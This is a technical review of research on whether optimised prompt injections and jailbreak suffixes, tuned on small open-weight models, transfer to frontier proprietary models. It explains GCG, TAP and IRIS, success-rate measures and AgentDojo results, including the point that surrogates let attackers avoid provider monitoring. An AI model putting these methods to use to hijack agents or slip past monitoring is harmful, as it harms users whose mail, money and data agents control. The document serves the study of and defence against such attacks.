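# Transfer of automatically optimised prompt injections from small open-weight models to frontier proprietary models

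## Prompt injection, surrogate models and how transfer is measured

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in an email, web page or document, hoping that an AI agent will read and follow it. The agent is a large language model with access to tools, so following the instruction can mean sending mail, moving money or deleting files in the user's name. Some attackers write injections by hand, and others use a program to search for wording that works. The program needs a model to test wording on, and a small open-weight model is convenient because anyone can download its parameters. But many of the agents worth attacking run on large proprietary models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's interface. The model used to tune the injection is called the surrogate, and the model under attack is called the target. An injection transfers if it works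 on the target without further tuning.

### Why an agent can obey a stranger

Suppose a user asks an agent who else will attend an event. The agent calls a calendar tool, which returns the entry, including a description that an outsider wrote. Before the model processes this, software flattens the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. A chat template inserts special markers to show where the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool's output begin. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that only these markers separate the parts. The same attention mechanism processes the user's request and the outsider's description.

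In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles commands into a database through a form field. SQL injection can be properly fixed because a database engine can keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token and has no such division to enforce. He gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's screening tool to approve the candidate. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, had demonstrated indirect attacks of this kind on Microsoft's Bing Chat almost three years earlier.

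Developers train models to give tool output less authority than the user's words. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models represent this distinction internally. They wrapped identical text in different role markers and trained a classifier, or probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. They then tested the probe on text whose style did not match its marker. In a case study on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning even when marked as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most. Rewording one family of attacks to remove the imitated style but keep the argument cut their success rate from 61% to 10%, which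 suggests that the style itself contributes to their success.

### Injections and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The user usually writes it, types it into the chat and reads the answer. A third party writes an indirect prompt injection, and the user is typically the victim. The injection succeeds when the model takes an action the attacker wants, such as sending an email from the user's account. Willison (2024), a software developer who often writes on the subject, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Usage still varies, and Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as prompt injection when it imitates a more privileged role.

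The distinction matters because much of the evidence on transfer comes from jailbreaks. A jailbreak has to overcome refusal training. An injection may request an ordinary action that the model would perform for the user, in which case the only obstacle is the model's ability to recognise that the request came from someone else. That could make injections easier to transfer between models. Other differences could make transfer harder. Hofer and colleagues note that an injection must steer an agent through several steps to a specific function call with the right arguments, whereas a jailbreak only has to elicit text. The injected text also sits in the middle of a tool's output, and the attacker may not know what request that output answers. Transfer rates for jailbreaks are therefore only weak evidence about how well injections transfer.

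### The optimisation problem

Hofer and colleagues write the agent's input as $C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})$. Here $x_{\text{fixed}}$ is everything the attacker cannot change (system instructions, user request, tool definitions), $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's own string of tokens, and $C$ places that string inside the email or document. The attacker picks a target output $y^{*}$ and looks for the string that makes it most probable:

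$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} P_{\theta}\big(y^{*} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

An attacker who does not know what the user will ask can tune one string over $k$ sample tasks, each with its own context and target output. The result is a universal attack:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} P_{\theta}\big(y^{*(i)} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}^{(i)}, x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

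The symbol $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the model that supplies the probabilities. When the attacker tunes on a surrogate, $\theta$ belongs to the surrogate, and neither formula rewards success on any other model, so transfer is a by-product. The obvious way to encourage it is to sum over several surrogates as well as several tasks. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this for jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. *ObliInjection* (2025), which attacks systems that combine text from many sources, reports significantly better transfer between models as the number of surrogates used in tuning grows.

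There is a second gap, between the target output $y^{*}$ and the behaviour the attacker wants, so even on the surrogate the search maximises only a proxy for success. Zou and colleagues targeted an opening phrase that agrees to the request rather than a complete harmful answer, because many different answers would serve and they expected a model that had begun by agreeing to go on to comply. Hofer and colleagues targeted a sentence in which the agent announces the action, because the exact tool call is long and one wrong character breaks it, but an agent can announce an action without taking it.

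### Two ways to search

Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which optimises an injection by swapping tokens. Trying every replacement at every position would take far too long, so GCG computes the gradient of the loss, here the negative log-probability of $y^{*}$, with respect to the token at each position. It uses this gradient to estimate roughly which replacements would help, samples some of them, measures their loss exactly by running the model, keeps the best one and repeats. GCG needs the model's weights and gradients (white-box access), so it cannot run on a model available only through an API. Its output is mostly unreadable, and filters that look for improbable text can catch it.

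*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a method built to find jailbreaks written in ordinary language. An attacker model writes several variations of an attack, and an evaluator model discards those that look unpromising. The rest go to the target model, the evaluator scores the answers, and the best attempts seed the next round. TAP needs only black-box access, since it uses nothing from the target except its answers. It jailbroke GPT-4 on 90% of the test requests, with about 29 queries per request. Branching into several variations per round, rather than one, raised success on GPT-4 Turbo from 48% to 84%, while pruning mainly saved queries.

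TAP can therefore run directly on a proprietary target, in which case no transfer is involved. Transfer matters only if the attacker runs TAP against a surrogate and then uses the finished text on another model. Reusing the attacker model is different from reusing its text. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning against one frontier model and then uses it to attack others, including GPT-6-Luna, on which it reports a high success rate. The attacker model's skill at writing attacks carries over, but this is not evidence that a fixed string would also transfer.

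### Why use a surrogate at all

Attacks through surrogate models predate language-model agents. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attacker who trains a substitute for someone else's classifier, crafts misleading inputs on the substitute and sends them to the original. With 800 queries, the attack made commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google misclassify 96% and 89% of such inputs. The attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) needed only the labels that a remote classifier returned, and made a system hosted by the company MetaMind misclassify 84% of the crafted inputs. These figures do not justify expecting similar success against agents, because the 2016 attackers trained their substitutes to imitate the victim and were satisfied with any wrong label. An attacker who downloads a language model is using one that another company trained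 for its own purposes, and needs the target to take a particular action.

GCG needs gradients, which closed models do not expose, so an attacker using it has to tune on a surrogate. Saving money is a weaker reason to use one, because a surrogate avoids query fees but tuning still takes computing time. In tests by Hofer and colleagues on one Nvidia H200 processor, a GCG run took about 1.5 hours for a single task and 21.9 hours for a universal string, compared with 0.6 and 2.4 hours for TAP. The expense is easier to justify if one string works against many victims. *Climbing the Hill* notes that an attacker may also not know which model an application uses, in which case they cannot tune on it directly.

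Secrecy is probably the best reason to use a surrogate model, because an attacker who tunes an injection on a private machine shows the provider nothing until the finished version arrives. Most attempts in a search fail, and failures on the target system leave traces. David C advises organisations that run language-model systems to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the early attempts may appear in the logs. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, quotes OpenAI's security chief on rapid-response systems that identify and block attack campaigns, and notes that a central provider can monitor its whole user base for new patterns.

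### What an attack can transfer across

An injection transfers across tasks if the same string works on the same model for user requests outside its tuning set. *ObliInjection* reports average success between 96% and 98% on unseen tasks from three datasets. Such figures do not measure transfer to other models.

Models of different sizes within one family share an architecture, a tokeniser and much of their training. Models from different families may share none of these. The tokeniser matters for GCG because GCG selects tokens, but the attacker can plant only text, which a target with a different tokeniser will split differently.

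Transfer between weakly and strongly defended models also depends on the direction. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often injections that hijacked one model also hijacked another on the same tasks. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models in 82.5% of those tasks on average, and in 90% on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Many that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found the same asymmetry for jailbreaks among open-weight models and therefore recommends larger ones as surrogates. Part of the asymmetry may be trivial, because a target that almost any injection can hijack will show high transfer from every source, whether or not the two models share a weakness.

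A frontier proprietary model usually differs from a small open-weight one in size, model family and defences. When an injection optimised on the small model fails on the frontier model, it is therefore unclear which difference stopped it. Separating their effects requires experiments that vary one factor and keep the others roughly constant.

### The measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and it depends heavily on how success is judged. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG jailbreaks on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The ASR was 93.3% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the answer was harmful. Injection tests can avoid this problem by checking whether the attacker's intended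 action happened, such as sending an email or transferring money. Some transfer tests replay every string on the target model and others replay only those that worked on the surrogate, so their rates are not comparable.

Success within $k$ attempts is the share of test cases in which at least one of $k$ attempts works. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, it equals

$$1 - (1 - p)^{k}$$

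A hypothetical attack with $p = 0.05$ has a $0.95^{4} \approx 0.81$ chance of failing on all four attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once is therefore about 19%, compared with 5% on a single attempt.

Real attempts are not independent, because some test cases are easier than others and repeated tries often reuse the same string. Suppose an attack succeeds 25% of the time on one test case in five and never on the rest. The average is still 5%, but success within four attempts drops to about 14%. If the attack always succeeds on one case in twenty and never on the others, the figure stays at 5% however many attempts are made. Uneven difficulty always makes success within several attempts less likely than it would be if the attempts were independent. Hofer and colleagues ran TAP directly against GPT-5, with four optimisation runs per task and six trials of each result. The universal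 and single-task versions had nearly the same ASR, at 4.7% and 4.5%, but the universal version compromised 30% of the test cases at least once and the single-task version about 14%. Twenty-four independent trials at those rates would have compromised about two thirds of the cases with either version.

Retention is the ASR on the target divided by the ASR of the same attacks on the surrogate:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{target}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{surrogate}}}$$

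An attack that works 60% of the time on the surrogate and 15% on the target retains a quarter of its success rate. This ratio can be used to compare attacks with different success rates on the surrogate, but it is misleading when those rates are low. A fall from 4% to 2%, for example, is a retention of 50% but may be noise. The ratio also includes successes that the untuned instruction would have had on the target anyway. A retention figure should therefore be reported with the absolute success rate on the target and the rate for the untuned instruction.

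## The adversarial suffixes of 2023 and the re-tests of their transfer

The belief that attacks tuned on small open models transfer easily to proprietary ones comes largely from a single jailbreak experiment. In July 2023 Zou and colleagues used GCG to find adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens that an attacker adds to a harmful request. They tuned the suffixes on open models and then tried them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attack had a high success rate on GPT-3.5 but worked only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. In their abstract they nonetheless called the suffixes "highly transferable", and Carnegie Mellon University announced in *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that the method worked "at a high success rate".

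### What the 2023 experiment measured

The main surrogates were Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, open chat models whose training data included conversations with ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues ran the search on this pair twice, with different random seeds, which produced two suffixes. For a third suffix, they added the open models Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B and optimised against all four together. Each run used the same 25 harmful requests and lasted 500 steps. Optimising against several models at once is simple only if they share a tokeniser, which limits the surrogates an attacker can combine.

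The team then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests they had built. An answer counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

| Prompt (success rate in %, 2023) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
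| Better of two suffixes tuned on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix tuned on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of the four prompts works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The headline figures come from the last row, which shows success within four attempts. No single short suffix worked on more than half of the requests for any target. The team scored PaLM 2 even more generously, sampling eight answers to each prompt and counting a success if any of them complied. The 66.0% rate therefore reflects up to 32 answers per request. The paper also reports its main results inconsistently, giving a top rate of 84% for the GPT models in the introduction but 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in the text.

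The 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 represents eight of 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface blocked many prompts before the model processed them, so the low rate may not be due to the model alone. They also got a harmful answer from Claude 2 by combining a suffix with a hand-written lead-in, but that attack was only partly automatic.

The jump on Claude Instant 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% could come from luck in the search rather than from joint tuning. The same change in tuning lowered the rate on GPT-4, and the comparison rests on only three suffixes, one tuned on four surrogates and two on a pair.

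Longer tuning did not help either. During the four-model run, transfer to the proprietary models improved for roughly the first half of the 500 steps and then declined, while the loss on the surrogates levelled off. The authors took this as a sign of overfitting to the surrogates.

Zou and colleagues also suggested an explanation for why the suffixes transferred better to GPT-3.5 than to Claude 2. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and earlier work on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer easily between a model and its copies. One way to test this is to train similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and see whether transfer to the originals improves. Zou and colleagues tuned a suffix on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs, and it had the highest transfer rate of the suffixes they compared. But that rate is an average over several proprietary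 models, so it does not show whether Claude in particular became easier to attack.

### The re-test on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, repeated the attack with a wider range of targets. They used 13 open models: two sizes each of Gemma, Guanaco, Llama2 and Vicuna, two versions of Starling-7B, and one each from the Koala, MPT and OpenChat families. Developers had trained the Gemma, Llama2 and Starling models for safety by preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The other seven had no such safety training.

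The measure was the increase in attack success that a suffix causes:

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max\big(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}}\big)$$

Subtracting the second term removes requests the model would have answered anyway. The Llama-Guard classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. For every surrogate or set of surrogates, the team tuned three suffixes and reported the mean. They tuned and tested on the same 25 requests, which should have favoured the attacker.

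"Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal" optimised suffixes on three sets of surrogates from the 2023 GCG paper: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. Some suffixes transferred to MPT, Koala and Guanaco-7B, but the mean increase in attack success rate was close to zero on all six preference-optimised models. The pattern was the same for BEAST, which searches without gradients, and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. Since AutoDAN's readable prompts also failed on these models, the unreadability of GCG's suffixes cannot be the whole reason they failed.

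Meade and colleagues let each search run for up to 24 hours. The average run took about 1,730 steps, more than three times as many as in 2023, and the earlier signs of overfitting suggest that the extra steps could have harmed transfer. But they also reproduced part of the original experiment with 500 steps, 388 unseen requests, the best of three suffixes and the original check for refusal phrases. The rates on Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT were similar to those of 2023, and Llama2-7B-Chat again showed no transfer. Zou and colleagues had listed Llama2-7B-Chat among their test models but, as Meade and colleagues point out, did not report a transfer rate for it. Most of the disagreement between the two papers therefore comes from the choice of target models.

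Suffixes tuned on Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat and vice versa, which is striking because the two models are so closely related. However, the 13B suffixes barely worked even on the 13B model. They raised the attack success rate by an average of 4 percentage points, and two of the three produced no harmful answers at all, so they were a poor test of transfer to the 7B model.

The failure of suffixes to transfer from the 7B to the 13B Llama 2 model may be more informative, because GCG can break the smaller model. In 2023, a suffix tuned on Llama2-7B-Chat had worked on 84% of unseen requests. By contrast, suffixes tuned on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, according to Zou and colleagues. Both transfers were to a larger model in the same family, so size alone cannot explain why only one failed.

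Safety training is the more promising explanation, although the re-test does not show that preference optimisation is the cause. Meade and colleagues trained two versions of the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one by preference optimisation and the other by ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. GCG broke both about equally fast. Meade and colleagues suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for preference optimisation to take effect, but this is untested.

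Another of their experiments indicates that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without becoming hard to attack. They fine-tuned a base Llama2-7B model on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat, and the copy refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-optimised models. After 100 steps of GCG, the attack success rate had risen by at least 40 points on the copy but had not risen on Llama2-7B-Chat.

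### Average, best and any

*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the re-test. It reports that a small share of suffixes, under 10%, work across many requests and models even though the attacker tuned each one on a single model and request.

They took 50 AdvBench requests, tuned one suffix for each request on a given surrogate, and tried every suffix with every request on every target. Let $x_j$ be the suffix tuned for request $q_j$. Let $J(q_i, x_j)$ equal 1 if the target gives a harmful answer to request $q_i$ with suffix $x_j$ attached, and 0 otherwise. With $N = 50$, the same attack has four different success rates:

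$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ASR}_{\text{matched}} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} J(q_i, x_i) \\
\text{ASR}_{\text{average}} &= \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} J(q_i, x_j) \\
\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} &= \max_{j}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} J(q_i, x_j) \\
\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_{j} J(q_i, x_j)
\end{aligned}
$$

The matched rate tests each suffix only on the request it was optimised for. The average rate is the expected success rate of a suffix picked at random, and the best rate is the success rate of the strongest single suffix. The "any" rate is the share of requests for which at least one of 50 different suffixes succeeds. The average rate can never exceed the best rate, which can never exceed the "any" rate, so an author can report a much higher number by choosing a different rate, without improving the attack.

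The next table compares the matched rate with the best rate for plain GCG suffixes. When the surrogate and target are the same model, the attack involves no transfer.

| Surrogate (matched → best, %) | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Vicuna-v1.5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 34 → 88 | 0 → 0 | 42 → 80 | 2 → 50 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama-3 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 18 | 44 → 94 | 10 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2 |
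| Mistral-v0.1 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 92 → 100 | 24 → 92 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 6 |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 54 → 92 | 2 → 58 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 54 → 80 | 8 → 54 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Huang and colleagues found that a suffix optimised for a different request usually worked better than one optimised for the request being tested, and that the strongest suffix had often failed on its own request. Luck is part of the reason, since restarting GCG with ten random seeds produced suffixes that varied widely in strength. Some starting requests also produced stronger suffixes than others across all ten seeds.

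In the table, the best suffix optimised on Llama-3 worked on 18% of requests to Llama-3 itself, while the Llama-3 suffix that did best on Vicuna worked on 94%, a "retention" of more than 500%. This ratio mostly reflects how much easier Vicuna is to break.

### When selection explains the disagreement

Choosing the best of many suffixes can explain why the two papers disagree on some targets. Suppose one suffix in ten works well on a model. A search through 50 suffixes would very probably find a good one, but the re-test used only three per set of surrogates, and the chance that none of the three is good is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. Even if one of the three worked on 80% of requests and the others on none, the reported mean would be only 27%.

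By contrast, Meade and colleagues found almost no transfer to Llama2-7B-Chat or to one of the Starling models, even when they looked for the best result from 21 sets of surrogates. This search covered roughly 60 suffixes and left out those tuned on the target itself. If one suffix in ten had worked, the chance of 60 independent failures would have been about 0.2%. Similarly, in tests by Huang and colleagues, the best suffix from any other surrogate reached 4% on Llama-2 and 2% on Llama-3. The share of GCG suffixes that transfers therefore depends on the target model, rather than being fixed at "under 10%". It is substantial for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna, and close to zero for the better-defended models.

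GPT-4 was among the well-defended models in these re-tests. Of the 250 suffixes from the five surrogates, the most successful worked on only one of 50 requests. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4. GPT-4's results are far below the 34.5% success rate reported in 2023, and nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly why. Zou and colleagues had warned the companies before publication and expected their examples to stop working. The re-tests also used stricter judges, which may account for some of the drop. Meade and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions from proprietary models because developers may have patched them or added filters.

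Selecting the best suffix also requires seeing the target's answers. In the experiment with 50 suffixes and 50 requests, this meant 2,500 queries to the target. An attacker who does this gives up much of the secrecy that made a surrogate attractive. The best suffix's success rate is a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but not of what happens when someone tunes one suffix on a surrogate and sends it once.

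### A stronger objective: IRIS

Huang and colleagues suspected that the rare successful suffixes work by switching off the model's refusal mechanism. Their attack, IRIS, adds a penalty to the tuning objective for internal activity associated with refusal. They tuned suffixes on Llama-3, chose one using 50 requests and tested it on 50 others.

| Attack tuned on Llama-3 (one suffix, %, 2025) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
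|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| IRIS with GCG | 86 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 14 | 60 | 56 |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | 90 | 52 | 86 | 76 |

Both the objective and the form of the attack affected the success rate. On GPT-4, adding the refusal penalty to GCG helped more than switching to AutoDAN did. On GPT-4o, switching to AutoDAN helped more, reaching 56% without the penalty, compared with 22% for GCG with it. AutoDAN starts from a jailbreak written by a person, so part of its success comes from that jailbreak rather than from the optimiser. An earlier version of the paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, had used the penalty with GCG only and also reported 22% on GPT-4o; the headline rate of 76% came with the change to AutoDAN.

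IRIS with AutoDAN also transferred to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. One suffix had success rates of 48% on o1-preview, 66% on o3-mini and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model. The surrogate had only eight billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues conclude that greater scale and capability do not by themselves make a model proportionally safer. The rates depend somewhat on the model used to judge the responses. On 200 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, the attack's success rate was 56% on GPT-4o and 26% on GPT-4 when judged by HarmBench's own classifier, but 44% and 32% when judged by Llama Guard 2.

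The success rate for the same attack on o1-mini varies widely depending on how it is calculated. The paper's appendix lists 538 successes, 1,023 prompts that an outer filter stopped and 939 that the model itself refused. The total of 2,500 matches 50 suffixes tried on 50 requests, so the average suffix worked 21.5% of the time. The best suffix worked on 54% of requests, and 88% of requests had at least one suffix that worked.

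### TAO-Attack and the persistence of GPT-3.5

In *TAO-Attack* (March 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues modified GCG again. Their objective penalises refusals and answers that only appear harmful, and their search ranks replacement tokens by a different rule. When they tuned a separate suffix for each request on Vicuna-7B, the attack succeeded every time.

They tuned one universal suffix on Vicuna-7B for the transfer test, using 25 requests and 500 steps, and then tried it on their full set of requests, which included those 25. An answer counted as a success only if it passed a check for refusal phrases, then reviews by GPT-4 Turbo and a person. They compared their attack with GCG and I-GCG, an improved version from 2025.

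| Suffix tuned on Vicuna-7B (%, 2026) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| I-GCG | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| TAO-Attack | 82 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

All four targets were already old. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to write some of their other test requests but did not attack it, so the experiment does not measure transfer to the frontier models of 2026. Even among these older targets, the improvement is almost entirely on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with 50 requests. If so, TAO-Attack succeeded on two requests against Gemini 2 Flash (4%), the same as I-GCG.

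Three years after the original experiment, a suffix from Vicuna still worked very well on GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues attributed this transfer to shared ChatGPT data, which may contribute but is not necessary. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the best suffix from Mistral-v0.1 reached 92% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 54% for the best from Vicuna, and even suffixes from Llama-2 reached 50%. If Vicuna's resemblance to ChatGPT were the main cause, Vicuna should have been the best surrogate. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 was easy to jailbreak, and that much of the early evidence for transfer came from testing on it.

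## From Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, Claude and Gemini: the AgentDojo experiment of 2026

In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues published an experiment on agents with tools, which the earlier experiments on adversarial suffixes had not included. They used GCG to tune injections on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, then replayed the finished strings on three larger Qwen models and four proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The strings hijacked the larger Qwen models in 22% to 36% of runs. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they worked less than 2% of the time.

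The experiment is the most direct test so far of whether injections tuned on a small open model work on frontier agents, and those produced by GCG mostly did not. The reason is harder to establish because every target outside the Qwen family was also a proprietary model with its developer's own defences.

### How AgentDojo decides that an attack worked

The experiment used a simulated environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. The agent works in one of four settings: an office workspace (with email, calendar and cloud storage), a Slack team, a travel agency or a bank. Each setting has a state, such as the messages in an inbox or the transactions in an account, which the agent's tools read and change. Fields that an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, contain placeholders for the attacker's text.

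Every setting has a list of user tasks and a list of attacker goals. AgentDojo pairs each task with each goal from the same setting, which gave 629 test cases in the first version:

$$\underbrace{40 \times 6}_{\text{workspace}} + \underbrace{21 \times 5}_{\text{Slack}} + \underbrace{20 \times 7}_{\text{travel}} + \underbrace{16 \times 9}_{\text{banking}} = 629$$

After each run, a short program checks whether the state matches the attacker's goal, for example whether an email went to the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The check gives no credit for partial success. One goal in the travel setting requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did only one of these, so the attack's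 success rate was 0%.

Two of the 2024 results matter for transfer. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. Small changes in wording also affected success. A hand-written injection worked on GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases when it addressed "the model", but in only 23.7% when it addressed GPT-4o as Claude. Even without an optimiser, a detail that fits one model can therefore roughly halve an attack's success on another.

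### The transfer test

Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four attacker goals from each setting by hand and combined them into 80 task pairs. Each of their GCG injections consists of the attacker's goal in plain English, with 15 tuned tokens before it and 15 after. In the single-task version, the search tunes those 30 tokens for one pair. In the universal version, it tunes them on 18 pairs from the workspace, Slack and banking settings, and the attacker can wrap them around any goal. The team ran each search four times with different random seeds and tested each resulting string six times, since an agent may act differently from one run to the next.

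Over all 80 pairs, GCG had a success rate on Qwen3-4B of 23.0% in its single-task version and 24.1% in its universal version. TAP, with GPT-5 as the attacker model, reached 44.6% and 45.2% respectively.

For the transfer test, the team used 20 pairs from the four settings. They chose pairs with seeds that had worked on Qwen3-4B, because a string that fails on its own surrogate can't be used to measure transfer. They ran four seeds per pair six times each, for a total of 480 runs per target for each version of the attack. The table also gives the retention for each target.

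| Model (2026 test) | Single-task ASR (%) | Retention (%) | Universal ASR (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3 | – | 47.5 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 40 | 36.0 | 76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 40 | 29.6 | 62 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 35 | 22.3 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | below 2 | below 4 | below 2 | below 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | below 2 | below 4 | below 2 | below 5 |
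| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 4 | below 2 | below 5 |

Model size does not easily explain the single-task results. The success rate drops sharply between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, but falls only another 0.3 percentage points on a model with seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B. Outside the Qwen family, the rate falls by a factor of more than ten. The strings also failed on GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than GPT-5.

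The comparison between the two larger Qwen models is a weaker test of size than their names suggest. Qwen3-235B-A22B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than Qwen3-32B uses. The universal strings were less effective on Qwen3-235B (29.6%) than on Qwen3-32B (36.0%), and they lost another seven points on the thinking variant, which reasons at length before it acts. Size and reasoning may both help models resist the strings a little, but neither comes close to explaining the results for GPT-5 and Claude.

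### How much the numbers can bear

Choosing pairs that had worked on the surrogate makes the surrogate look more vulnerable than it is. The single-task rate on Qwen3-4B was 23.0% over all runs but 61.3% in the transfer subset. Some of that increase is real, because the chosen strings are better than average, but some may be luck. A string with a true success rate of 5% has a 26% chance of working at least once in six trials ($1 - 0.95^6$), and if it does, its measured rate will be at least 17%. If the surrogate's figure comes from the same trials used to select the pairs, it is too high, and the retention figures are too low. This could account for part of the drop between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B.

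A second problem has the opposite effect. Each GCG string contains the attacker's goal as an ordinary instruction, which an agent may obey regardless of the tuned tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the bare instruction worked about 25% of the time in the Slack setting, 20% in banking, and almost never in workspace and travel, an average of roughly 11%. Hofer and colleagues report no corresponding baseline for the larger Qwen models. If the bare instruction also worked on them 11% of the time, nearly half of the 24.7% success rate on Qwen3-32B would not be due to the tuning. The true proportion could be higher, because the selection favours pairs that are easy to attack.

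The 480 runs also provide much less information than 480 independent trials would, because they cover only 20 task pairs and the universal attack has only four strings. In the worst case, where an attack always works on some pairs and never on others, a rate of 25% has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Testing every model on the same pairs removes some of this noise from the comparisons, but the ranking of the three larger Qwen models is still uncertain. The fall to below 2% is much more certain, because it appears on three proprietary models and with both versions of the attack.

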